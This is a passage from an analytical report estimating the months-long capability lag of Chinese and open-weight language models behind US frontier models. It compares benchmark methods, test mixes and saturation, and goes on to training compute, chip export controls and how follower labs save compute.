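| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.0 |

DeepSeek's software score more than doubled in the seven months between R1 and V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking, released less than three months after V3.1, scored 1.4 points higher on software. It beat Opus 4 by a good margin on science and mathematics, and beat GPT-5 on one of the mathematics sets, but scored below both on software. GPT-5 was already three months old by then and still ahead on most tests, so the overall lag must have been longer than three months.

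### The first half of 2026

Epoch AI's average open-weight lag was four months for January to May 2026, up from three. Edwards and Emberson correctly describe the gap as "slightly larger" than before, but the increase isn't good evidence that the gap was growing. The earlier average covers 34 months, including the long wait for a match to GPT-4, the weeks after R1 and the slump of late 2025. The later average covers only five months, and in the table above, lags were getting shorter during that time.

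A larger change was in how many months of progress a point represented. With the speed-up that Epoch AI found after the first reasoning models, a 7-point gap went from representing 14 months of progress to six. A follower that stayed 7 points behind throughout would have seen its lag in months more than halve around the time of R1, without getting closer in capability.

The LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks gives the clearest case that the gap grew. It divides each benchmark's scale into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measures the lag between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each step. It dates each of the roughly 110 lags by the release of the open-weight model. The lags were shortest around R1 and have trended upward since, to 8–10 months on tests with private questions and 4–6 months on public tests. The trend has the same shape on both sets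 of tests, which is some evidence that it is real. But many of the scores from 2023 and 2024 come from the developers themselves, and Claude Opus 4.7 made the first round of decisions on which steps to count. The analysis also predates the strongest open-weight releases of the summer.

yaroslavvb found the opposite trend. In that series, the lag on the Artificial Analysis index peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, and had come down to between two and three and a half months by June 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the shortest lag on record there, 2.2 months behind Claude Sonnet 4.6. CAISI tested the same model the same spring and put it about eight months behind.

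CAISI's next estimate of the gap was shorter. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI judged its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI had judged V4 Pro, the best Chinese model when it was released 53 days before GLM-5.2, equivalent to GPT-5, which is four months older than GPT-5.2. These two comparisons are not enough to extrapolate from, though. The two Chinese models did about equally well on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language (41.7% for GLM-5.2 and 43.8% for V4 Pro, with error margins of about five points), while GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI measured it significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

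Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, called the gap between the top American and Chinese models "effectively closed", with the US ahead by 2.7% in March, according to China Daily. That percentage makes the gap sound smaller than it is, and it can't be converted into months. It comes from Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce Elo-style ratings, which percentages describe badly because they depend on where the scale starts. For example, on Arena's front-end coding list in July, Kimi K3 had 1,679 points and Claude Fable 5 had 1,631. A lead of 48 points means that voters would prefer Kimi about 57% of the time. The lead is 2.9% as a percentage, but it would be 1.8% if Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, which wouldn't change how often either model wins.

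Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15% early in 2026 and about 9% in May, according to the same article. Stanford reported 2.7% between those dates, so the two were clearly measuring different things.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, with the weights to follow on July 27. Axios wrote in *China just erased America's AI lead* that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that K3 had overturned the conventional view of a six-to-eight-month lag.

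There was evidence for the claim. K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, just behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and was the first Chinese model to top Arena's front-end coding list. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks on Moonshot's own list, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

But scaling01 also noted that 24 of the 35 benchmarks were vision and agent tasks, and that the list had no serious tests of mathematics, cybersecurity or work with long documents. Epoch AI tested K3 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. K3 solved about 39%, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic came close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

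scaling01 then calculated the lag on two indices. On the Artificial Analysis index it was between 1.2 and 1.6 months. On the ECI, with a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months, or 6.1 months using fitted trend lines. scaling01 prefers the ECI because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, whose weights are set by hand. Epoch has since raised K3's score to 157.3, but it also raised GPT-5.4 Pro's, so the lower bound of 4.4 months still holds.

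On the ECI, K3 continued the recovery from late 2025 but didn't close the gap. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi pointed out that its preliminary score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. In *Import AI 465* (2026), Jack Clark, who is not a neutral observer because he co-founded Anthropic, thought K3 was brittle in a way that suggested tuning for benchmarks. SemiAnalysis's experience is stronger evidence because it conflicts with the firm's own numbers. The firm still prefers Fable 5 for daily work, although K3 may score higher on the composite that Cloutier and colleagues built.

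Cloutier and colleagues nevertheless find that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new period of language model history. They distinguish three periods (early scaling, reasoning and agents), each starting when a closed model opened a new gap, and measure how long open-weight models took to catch up with that model. This took 8.5 months in the reasoning period and 4.8 months in the agent period, from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Kimi K2.6.

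This is a plausible account of why the gap opens and closes, but weak evidence that it halves each time. Three periods give only two ratios, and the second depends on which model starts the agent period. Cloutier and colleagues start it with Opus 4.5 because experts regard that model as the turning point, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own tests. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which is well over half of the previous period's 8.5 months. Their method also measures only how long a follower takes to match the first model of a period, even if the leaders have released newer models by then. OpenAI's o3 was already out when DeepSeek matched o1-preview in May 2025.

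All of these lags are measured from public release. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Measured from the end of GPT-4's training, Meta's lag would have been almost two years rather than 16 months. They also estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos, in mid-February 2026, and the release of Fable 5 in June.

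### After Kimi K3

The leaders moved ahead again, as they had after R1. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Google followed with Gemini 4 Argon in October. From late July until Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, Chinese developers released only smaller, cheaper "Flash" models. According to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site iFeng, many people in China had begun to wonder whether the country's models were finished.

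Measurements from those weeks conflict. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Mozilla found the best open model three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index as of September 1. It also estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from METR's time horizons, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy. By late October, the gap on the Artificial Analysis index was 12 points, according to 佘, and Kimi K3.1 Pro then cut it to three.

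Part of the jump from three points to 12 may come from a change in the index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in June, and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 53 in October. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so Artificial Analysis probably switched to harder tests in between. Harder tests can widen the gap between strong models even if the models don't change.

The fall from 12 points to three is easier to interpret, because both figures come from the same week. The only model ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro in Willison's comparison was Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. Strict matching on this index therefore puts K3.1 Pro less than two months behind. The index favours followers, as the results for V4 Pro and K3 showed, but the leaders' new models had opened a large gap and Moonshot closed most of it within weeks.

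EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), published on December 4, by contrast puts K3.1 Pro at 46 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. These figures nearly match those of the best open-weight model before K3.1 Pro came out, so they may be a mix-up, or they may reflect a lower reasoning setting. EconoTimes also reports results from the Progress Index, which began in late October. On that index, K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an American closed model that the article doesn't name, and Amazon's open-weight Ergo took 177 days to reach the level of Fable 5.

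More specialised tests from the autumn show longer lags. In September, Epoch AI tested models on photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture and found that open-weight models trailed by about seven months. In October, it estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, though that estimate covered only cybersecurity.

The most recent general estimates from Epoch AI and CAISI date from May and July, before Kimi K3.1 Pro and well before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. scaling01 found that Moonshot's models had been improving by 13.8 ECI points a year. At that pace, K3.1 Pro would score about 161, just under four points above K3. GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, is the first closed model known to score that high, so a rough estimate of K3.1 Pro's lag at launch is about six months. If K3.1 Pro is better than that and equals Fable 5, the lag would be 4.5 months.

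## Why do estimates of the same gap range from three months to ten?

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on April 24, 2026. yaroslavvb's matching on the Artificial Analysis index put it 2.2 months behind the frontier, DeepSeek estimated three to six months, and CAISI estimated about eight. The estimates differ mainly because the evaluators used different tests. V4 Pro was nearly level with the leaders on some tests and far behind on others, so its estimated lag depends on how many of each kind go into the average.

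Sampling error explains very little of the range. CAISI's margin for V4 Pro is ±28 points. If GPT-5 scored about the same 800 points as V4 Pro, the frontier rose 460 points in the 8.5 months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month. At that rate, 28 points is about two weeks of progress. The margin accounts for chance in which tasks a model solved, but not for the choice of tests.

### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

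DeepSeek based its estimate on standard reasoning tests. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were four to five months old, and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were about two months old. Strict matching on these tests would give a lag of only about two months, and CAISI read DeepSeek's data the same way. DeepSeek's own, longer estimate was therefore fairly modest.

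DeepSeek's results imply a longer lag on agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools such as a command line. On the company's internal test, V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was almost seven months old, and approached Opus 4.5, which was five months old. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* describes DeepSeek's estimate as broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months.

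Two of the nine tests CAISI ran are *held-out benchmarks*, whose questions are kept private so that developers can't train on them. The table compares V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 2.6 months earlier.

| Test (percentage solved) | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PortBench (software) | Held out | 78 | 60 | 44 |
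| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | Held out | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated) |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96 | 95 | 96 |
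| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 99 | 94 | 96 |

On the last six tests, V4 Pro is about level with Opus 4.6 and scores higher on four. If CAISI had run only those six, it would probably have reported a lag of two or three months. On the first three tests, V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points and GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39.

Those three tests with large gaps also make up half the weight in V4 Pro's score. CAISI weights its five subjects equally and splits each subject's weight equally among its tests. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 were the only tests V4 Pro took in their subjects, so each counts for a fifth of its score, and PortBench counts for a tenth.

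Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of a newsletter about open models, object to all three benchmarks. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of the cybersecurity test and estimated the rest, PortBench is private, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. The last objection is the weakest, since CAISI scored every model in its comparison the same way. The objection to the cybersecurity test matters more, because its estimated score carries a fifth of the weight.

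### Can outsiders trust the result?

Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench, and CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to win. Its independence is also in doubt. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman writing to the commerce secretary, complained that one CAISI director had lost the job after four days and that the next had resigned after three months, and cited reports that CAISI had been unable to publish some of its model assessments. If officials can hold back assessments, the published ones may be a selection. (Khanna was worried about missing reports on Chinese censorship, and did not accuse CAISI of skewing its scores.)

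CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and didn't choose tests by their results. It also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to rule out configuration errors.

Committing to tests in advance stops an evaluator from dropping those that give an unwelcome answer, but not from including tests on which Chinese models are already known to be weak. Four days before V4 Pro came out, *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) named ARC-AGI-2 as a test on which open-weight models were very far behind. But ARC-AGI-2 comes from an independent foundation, and leaving it out because Chinese models do badly on it would also be biased.

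Outside evidence gives some support to CAISI's estimate of eight months. Britain's AISI ran 70 tests of narrow cybersecurity skills and, according to Clark, placed V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which makes its lag five to eight and a half months. DeepSeek's internal agent test suggests a lag of five to seven months. CAISI's estimate is near the top of AISI's range and a month above DeepSeek's, while the two-month estimate is well below both.

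CAISI plans to publish a fuller description of PortBench, but publishing the tasks would let developers train on them and ruin the test.

### Public and held-out tests

The LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks found the same split across many models. Followers trailed by four to six months on nine public tests, such as GPQA-Diamond and Terminal-Bench, and by eight to ten months on eight held-out tests, such as FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-2 and METR's time horizons. Public tests make the lag look shorter, by almost half if the held-out results are right.

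One cause is training for the tests. In the crudest case, a developer fails to remove test questions from its training data, so the model has already seen the answers. Probably more often, the developer trains on tasks that closely resemble the test. Lambert describes a market in *reinforcement learning environments*, which are practice tasks with automatic grading. The leading American companies pay enormous sums for new ones, and followers buy them later at a steep discount. If someone can build an environment that mirrors a test in a popular index, Chinese developers can keep up on that test.

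This kind of training produces real skill, but the skill may be narrower than the score suggests. Lambert thinks the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American leaders do, because they want to appear close behind. But Lambert calls it naive to attribute their results to overfitting alone, since their models also do unexpectedly well on many obscure tests.

Training can't explain the whole difference, though. The held-out tests include more research mathematics, long tasks and new kinds of puzzle, which might be harder for followers even if every question were public. CAISI's largest gap by odds of success, a factor of about five, is on a public test, CTF-Archive-Diamond.

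Some of the extra lag on held-out tests may also come from flaws in the tests. OpenAI had access to some FrontierMath problems. Evaluators have to send ARC-AGI questions through the leaders' own services to test closed models, so the leaders may have seen them. Both would raise the closed models' scores. Evaluators also often use outside companies to host Chinese models, to keep the questions from the developers, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

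Ten months is therefore best read as a high estimate for general capability. The LessWrong post, however, speculates that the lag is even longer on real work than on held-out tests, because the leaders have more business customers to learn from.

### Unreleased models

Nearly all published estimates measure the lag from the leader's public release to the follower's. This understates the leaders' advantage, because they tend to hold finished models back longer than followers do.

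The first reason is that the model a follower has matched existed before it was released. Suppose a follower releases a model equal to Claude Fable 5 exactly six months after Fable 5 came out. SemiAnalysis estimated that Fable 5 finished training about 114 days before its release. Counted from then, the lag would be 9.7 months, minus the time the follower took to release its own model after training it. That is an extreme case. scaling01 thinks the more thorough safety testing in American companies could account for about a month.

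The second effect is that the best unreleased model is stronger than the best public one. Including it lengthens the forward-looking lag but doesn't change how long ago the frontier passed the follower's level. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, would score 161 on the ECI. Kimi K3 was so far below this that including Mythos left its backward-looking lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. The Chinese trend line, however, would not reach 161 until March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's announcement (90% band: 8.7 to 14.4 months).

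A forum exchange titled *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* shows how much the estimate depends on this choice. The opening post claimed that, ignoring Mythos, Kimi K2.6 was less than two months behind because it scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index and Opus 4.6 scored 53. The two releases were actually almost two and a half months apart. A reply put the true gap at about six months, since Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February.

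An unreleased model isn't stronger at everything. In CAISI's July tests, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified (90% to 81%), matched it within the margin of error on PortBench, and scored slightly lower on CTF-Archive-Diamond.

Whether to count unreleased models depends on what the estimate is for. An estimate of when a capability will reach the public in open-weight form should count only public releases. A comparison of what companies or countries can do for themselves should count from the end of training, which gives a longer lag.

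### Software and token budgets

A model doing an agent task needs a *harness*, the program that gives it the task, runs its commands and returns the results. CAISI uses the same basic harness for every model and limits how much text each may process. Brand and Lambert argue that this underrates models trained to work in richer harnesses such as Claude Code. They point out that tests with basic harnesses and text limits make it look as if models can't port large applications to another programming language, although engineers had already used AI to port Bun, a large software project, from Zig to Rust.

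It isn't clear that a basic harness favours either side, since leaders and followers both do worse with one. Brand believes the best open-weight models are close to the closed ones in real performance, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead.

The budget has a more predictable effect, because a model that needs more steps or longer reasoning is more likely to run out. CAISI allows 1 million "weighted tokens" for each PortBench or cybersecurity task. An output token counts in full, a new input token counts as 0.23, and every input token, including repeats, adds another 0.02. An agent usually rereads its history at each step. If it takes 150 steps with an average history of 100,000 tokens, it rereads 15 million tokens, which uses 300,000 of the budget.

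Testing models on a fixed budget tends to make followers look further behind than their own published results do. *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* notes that Moonshot ran all of K3's published benchmarks at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol use on similar tests. Unlimited effort makes the lag look shorter. Neither measure is wrong, because someone paying for the work needs to know what a model can do within a budget, while someone worried about what a determined user could get out of it needs to know its maximum.

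Prompts also affect these estimates. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended prompt when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. An evaluator who skips this kind of tuning makes the follower look further behind.

CAISI also tested the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but the public can't use those versions. In cybersecurity, where the safeguards block many requests, this makes the measured gap wider than the one ordinary users would find.

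### Saturated tests

A test is *saturated* when the best models solve almost all of it. Saturation makes a follower look closer because the leader has little room left to score higher. CAISI's three mathematics tests are an example. On SMT 2025, GPT-5.5 scored 98.7% and V4 Pro 95.7%, a difference of less than two of the test's 58 problems. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a problem were more than three times V4 Pro's, but the test has too few problems to show whether that difference is real.

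In an index that averages percentages, each saturated test shrinks the overall gap because strong models score almost the same on it. Item response theory is less affected because a test that every strong model passes has little influence on their estimated abilities. But no method can detect a difference that the tests didn't measure.

Saturation may also explain part of the difference between short and long tasks. The gap AISI found was somewhat longer on simulated network attacks than on its narrow tests, and *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* notes that the narrow benchmark was approaching saturation.

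### Percentages and preference rankings

Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures of 10–15% on average over the previous year, 9% in May and 6% in June. Bloomberg's figure for September was still about 3%, although the gap would have closed in August at the pace from May to June.

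As with Arena's ratings, such a percentage depends on where the scale starts. The best models score about 160 on the ECI, so Epoch's average gap of 8 points is only 5%, but it corresponds to almost seven months. Small percentages make the lag look shorter than it is, since readers tend to take 3% to mean "nearly equal".

Preference rankings such as Arena's also tend to make strong models look alike. Voters reward what they can see in a single exchange, such as an attractive web page, and may not notice a subtle error or a weakness that only appears after hours of work. Axios relied heavily on Arena's rankings when it announced the end of America's lead. Strict matching on those rankings gives K3 no lag in front-end coding and a lag of at most a few weeks in general text, because it ranked ahead of Opus 4.8 there. The ECI gave the same model a lag of more than four months.

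### The mix of skills

Even good tests give different lags because followers are closer in some skills than in others. K3 was less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which emphasizes agent tasks and coding, but according to scaling01 it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath. The lag looks shorter on an index full of coding and tool use than on one full of research mathematics or unfamiliar puzzles.

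The lag of GLM-5.2 likewise ranges from yaroslavvb's 3.4 months on the Artificial Analysis index to CAISI's six.

CAISI changed its mix of tests between its two assessments. The July report on GLM-5.2 has no abstract reasoning tests, so it leaves out ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which V4 Pro had done worst. On the seven software, science and mathematics tests that both models took, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other. Yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to an American model four months newer than the one it matched to V4 Pro. Most of that difference must come from the cybersecurity tests, where GLM-5.2 did better, and from the change in the mix of tests. The four-month difference is therefore weak evidence that Chinese developers gained two months on the frontier between the two assessments.

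The mix of tests in an index also goes out of date. Lambert estimates that the industry shifts its focus to new skills every 12 to 18 months, and that the leaders are now moving from coding into fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, which have few good tests. Until evaluators build them, an index will mostly measure the skills that followers have had the longest to copy, and the lag will look shorter than it is.

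### A range for general capability

A reasonable estimate of the lag for the best open-weight or Chinese model, measured from public release to public release, is four to eight months, or six as a single number.

The range is based mainly on estimates from Epoch AI and CAISI, which both combine many tests and adjust for their difficulty. Epoch's matching gives four months under its lenient rule and six under its strict one. CAISI's two assessments in 2026 give six and eight months. Epoch's average score gap of 8 points has a 90% interval of 7 to 11, or six to nine months at 14 points a year. *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* draws on a much wider set of test results and user reports and reaches a similar answer, with a minimum of four months and a median guess of six.

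Estimates under three months come from preference rankings, single indices heavy in coding, or tests that the follower chose. They can be accurate for the skills they cover, but they aren't evidence about general capability. Estimates of nine or ten months come mostly from held-out tests, which measure something important but have their own biases towards a long lag. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives a figure of up to nine months, but as a possibility rather than a measurement.

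For any single model, the estimated lag is uncertain by at least two months in either direction. No evaluator publishes an error margin that includes the choice of tests, which is the largest source of error. Public questions, saturated tests and unreleased models all make the lag look shorter, and public questions alone may nearly halve it. Fixed budgets and untuned prompts make it look longer, but the one measured effect, from Z.ai's mathematics prompt, accounted for only 5–10% of a score. The true lag is therefore more likely to be above six months than below. Counting from the end of training would add perhaps one to three months.

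## How far behind are followers in computing power, and why is their capability gap smaller?

The best Chinese models of early 2026 were trained with roughly a tenth of the compute used for GPT-5, and less than was used for GPT-4 in 2023. At the usual pace of efficiency gains, developers need about two years to make up for having a tenth of the compute. Chinese developers trail in capability by only four to eight months, so they must be saving compute in ways that the leaders can't or needn't use.

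### Training compute

Epoch AI estimates how much compute went into individual models and labels each estimate as confident, likely or speculative. The ECI scores here are from May 2026.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 142.0 |
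| DeepSeek-R1 (update) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 used 28% as much training compute as GPT-4 and scored 22 points higher. Its score is between Grok 4's and GPT-5's, which matches the frontier in July 2025, six months before Kimi K2.5's release.

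Training became more efficient for all developers between GPT-4 and Kimi K2.5, so beating GPT-4 with less compute is less remarkable than it looks. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the compute needed to develop a model of a given capability falls about threefold each year. Over the 2.9 years between the two models, that is a factor of 23, so by January 2026 a developer should have been able to reach GPT-4's level with about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Moonshot used six times that for Kimi K2.5.

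The comparison with GPT-5 is more informative about followers, but it depends on the least certain figure, Epoch's speculative estimate of GPT-5's compute. If that estimate is right, GPT-5 took 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and 16 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2. If it is off by a factor of three in either direction, the ratio for Kimi K2.5 could be anything from 4 to 34. Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the May 2025 update of R1 is more reliable, since neither compute estimate is speculative. The two models have almost the same score, and DeepSeek released its model three months after Anthropic, using an eighth of the compute.

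More compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Grok 4 may have taken seven or eight times as much compute as GPT-5, but it scored lower.

Moonshot hasn't published the training compute of Kimi K3. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on K3's technical report, notes that the company disclosed neither the number and type of its chips nor the number of training tokens. But Moonshot did publish K3's active parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives 104 billion, against 32 billion for Kimi K2 a year earlier. Each token therefore costs about three times as much to process. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). With the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, K3 would have taken

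- 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens again;
- 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP if it used 33 trillion, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro.

So K3 probably took between half and all of GPT-4's compute, not counting the later rounds of training. Epoch's May data has no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so it is unclear how K3 compares with its American rivals. *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* puts the effective size of Opus 4.8 at six times K3's and that of Mythos 5 at 14 times, but it assumes that K3 had 65 billion active parameters. With the correct 104 billion, the ratios fall to about four and nine.

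### Total computing power and export controls

Training compute covers only the final training run. Developers also need compute for experiments and for serving users, and followers' shortfall in this compute is at least as large. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

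Researchers add up different kinds of chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. All of China's developers, cloud providers and apps shared about 2 million, only slightly more than OpenAI used alone. That total is inferred from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. The smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the total is uncertain too.

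China's share is smaller if we count only chips that Chinese companies bought legally. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts it at just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and falling. By location, 72% of all AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China. Neither figure includes the chips Chinese companies rent in other countries.

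US export controls keep China's stock small by limiting both the chips it can buy and the chips it can make. The main domestic supplier is Huawei, whose best chip of 2026 has roughly half the arithmetic performance of the H100. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips this year, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's output is worth 23 million. That is less than 4%, for two reasons:

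- **Memory.** An AI chip needs stacks of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM) beside its processor to feed it data, and Chinese manufacturers make very little. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory. With only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.
- **Lithography.** The controls bar China from buying the machines that print the finest circuits, so Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors on a given area as Nvidia's, TSMC.

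The controls change with US policy. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a much better chip than any it had previously approved for China. McGuire argues against these sales in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calculating that three million H200s would give China more compute than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029.

Moonshot's disclosures give some idea of the chips a follower uses. It tested K3's ability to write low-level chip code on H200s and on processors from an "alternative vendor", and Tom's Hardware read its disclosures as pointing to Nvidia's export-grade chips and a second, unnamed supplier. Wallstreetcn guesses that Moonshot has thousands of H100-generation chips but can't deploy Nvidia's newer, tightly linked systems on a large scale.

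The shortage is more visible in the service than in the benchmark scores. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* (genaiassembling) reports that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3 came out. After K3.1 Pro followed in October, subscribers complained that a few complex tasks nearly exhausted their monthly allowance. Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026) describes research and customers competing for the same chips, so each success worsens the shortage. A follower can match a leader's model from six months ago and still be unable to serve nearly as many people.

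### How followers save compute

The updated R1 needed an eighth of the compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three months of ordinary efficiency gains explain a factor of 1.3, leaving a factor of about 6 unexplained. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 almost six months later with an eleventh of the compute. Ordinary gains explain a factor of 1.7, leaving nearly 7, though the estimate of GPT-5's compute is so rough that the remainder could be anywhere from 2 to 20.

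Followers themselves favor **better algorithms** as the explanation. The most obvious saving in compute comes from mixture-of-experts designs. Moonshot AI's K3, for example, uses only 16 of its 896 "experts" (blocks of parameters) at a time, so it activates about 4% of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a tenth of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3. *Kimi K3* (2026) credits changes to the architecture, training method and data for a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2. In South Korea, SKT trained A.X K2 on 8.5 trillion tokens, down from about 10 trillion for its predecessor, yet the new model scored over 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes the gain to better data processing.

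These gains are real, but they don't clearly exceed the leaders'. Moonshot improved by a factor of 2.5 in a year, while the industry usually improves by a factor of about three. Epoch AI doubts that companies with little compute find new methods faster, because testing a method takes compute and the leaders pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, against $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Followers also publish much of what they invent, so the leaders can use it. One comparison favors a follower. Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b came out within two weeks of each other in 2025 and used almost the same compute, but Qwen3 scored five points higher. However, their error ranges overlap, and OpenAI had little reason to put its best methods into a model it was giving away.

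**Copying a direction that already works** takes less compute than finding one. Most of a developer's research compute goes into experiments, many of which fail, and a follower can skip those whose answers are clear from the leader's released product. Epoch AI's example outside language models is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a system that scored 80 in a standard competition where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. After OpenAI announced o1, several companies built reasoning models within months. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with perhaps 4 × 10^25 for o1, though the o1 figure is another guess.

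Leaders copy too. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to reproduce OpenAI's reasoning method. Followers also can't skip all the experiments, and MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Even a follower that knew exactly what to do on the day a leader released a model would need perhaps three months to train its own, which is most of a four-month lag.

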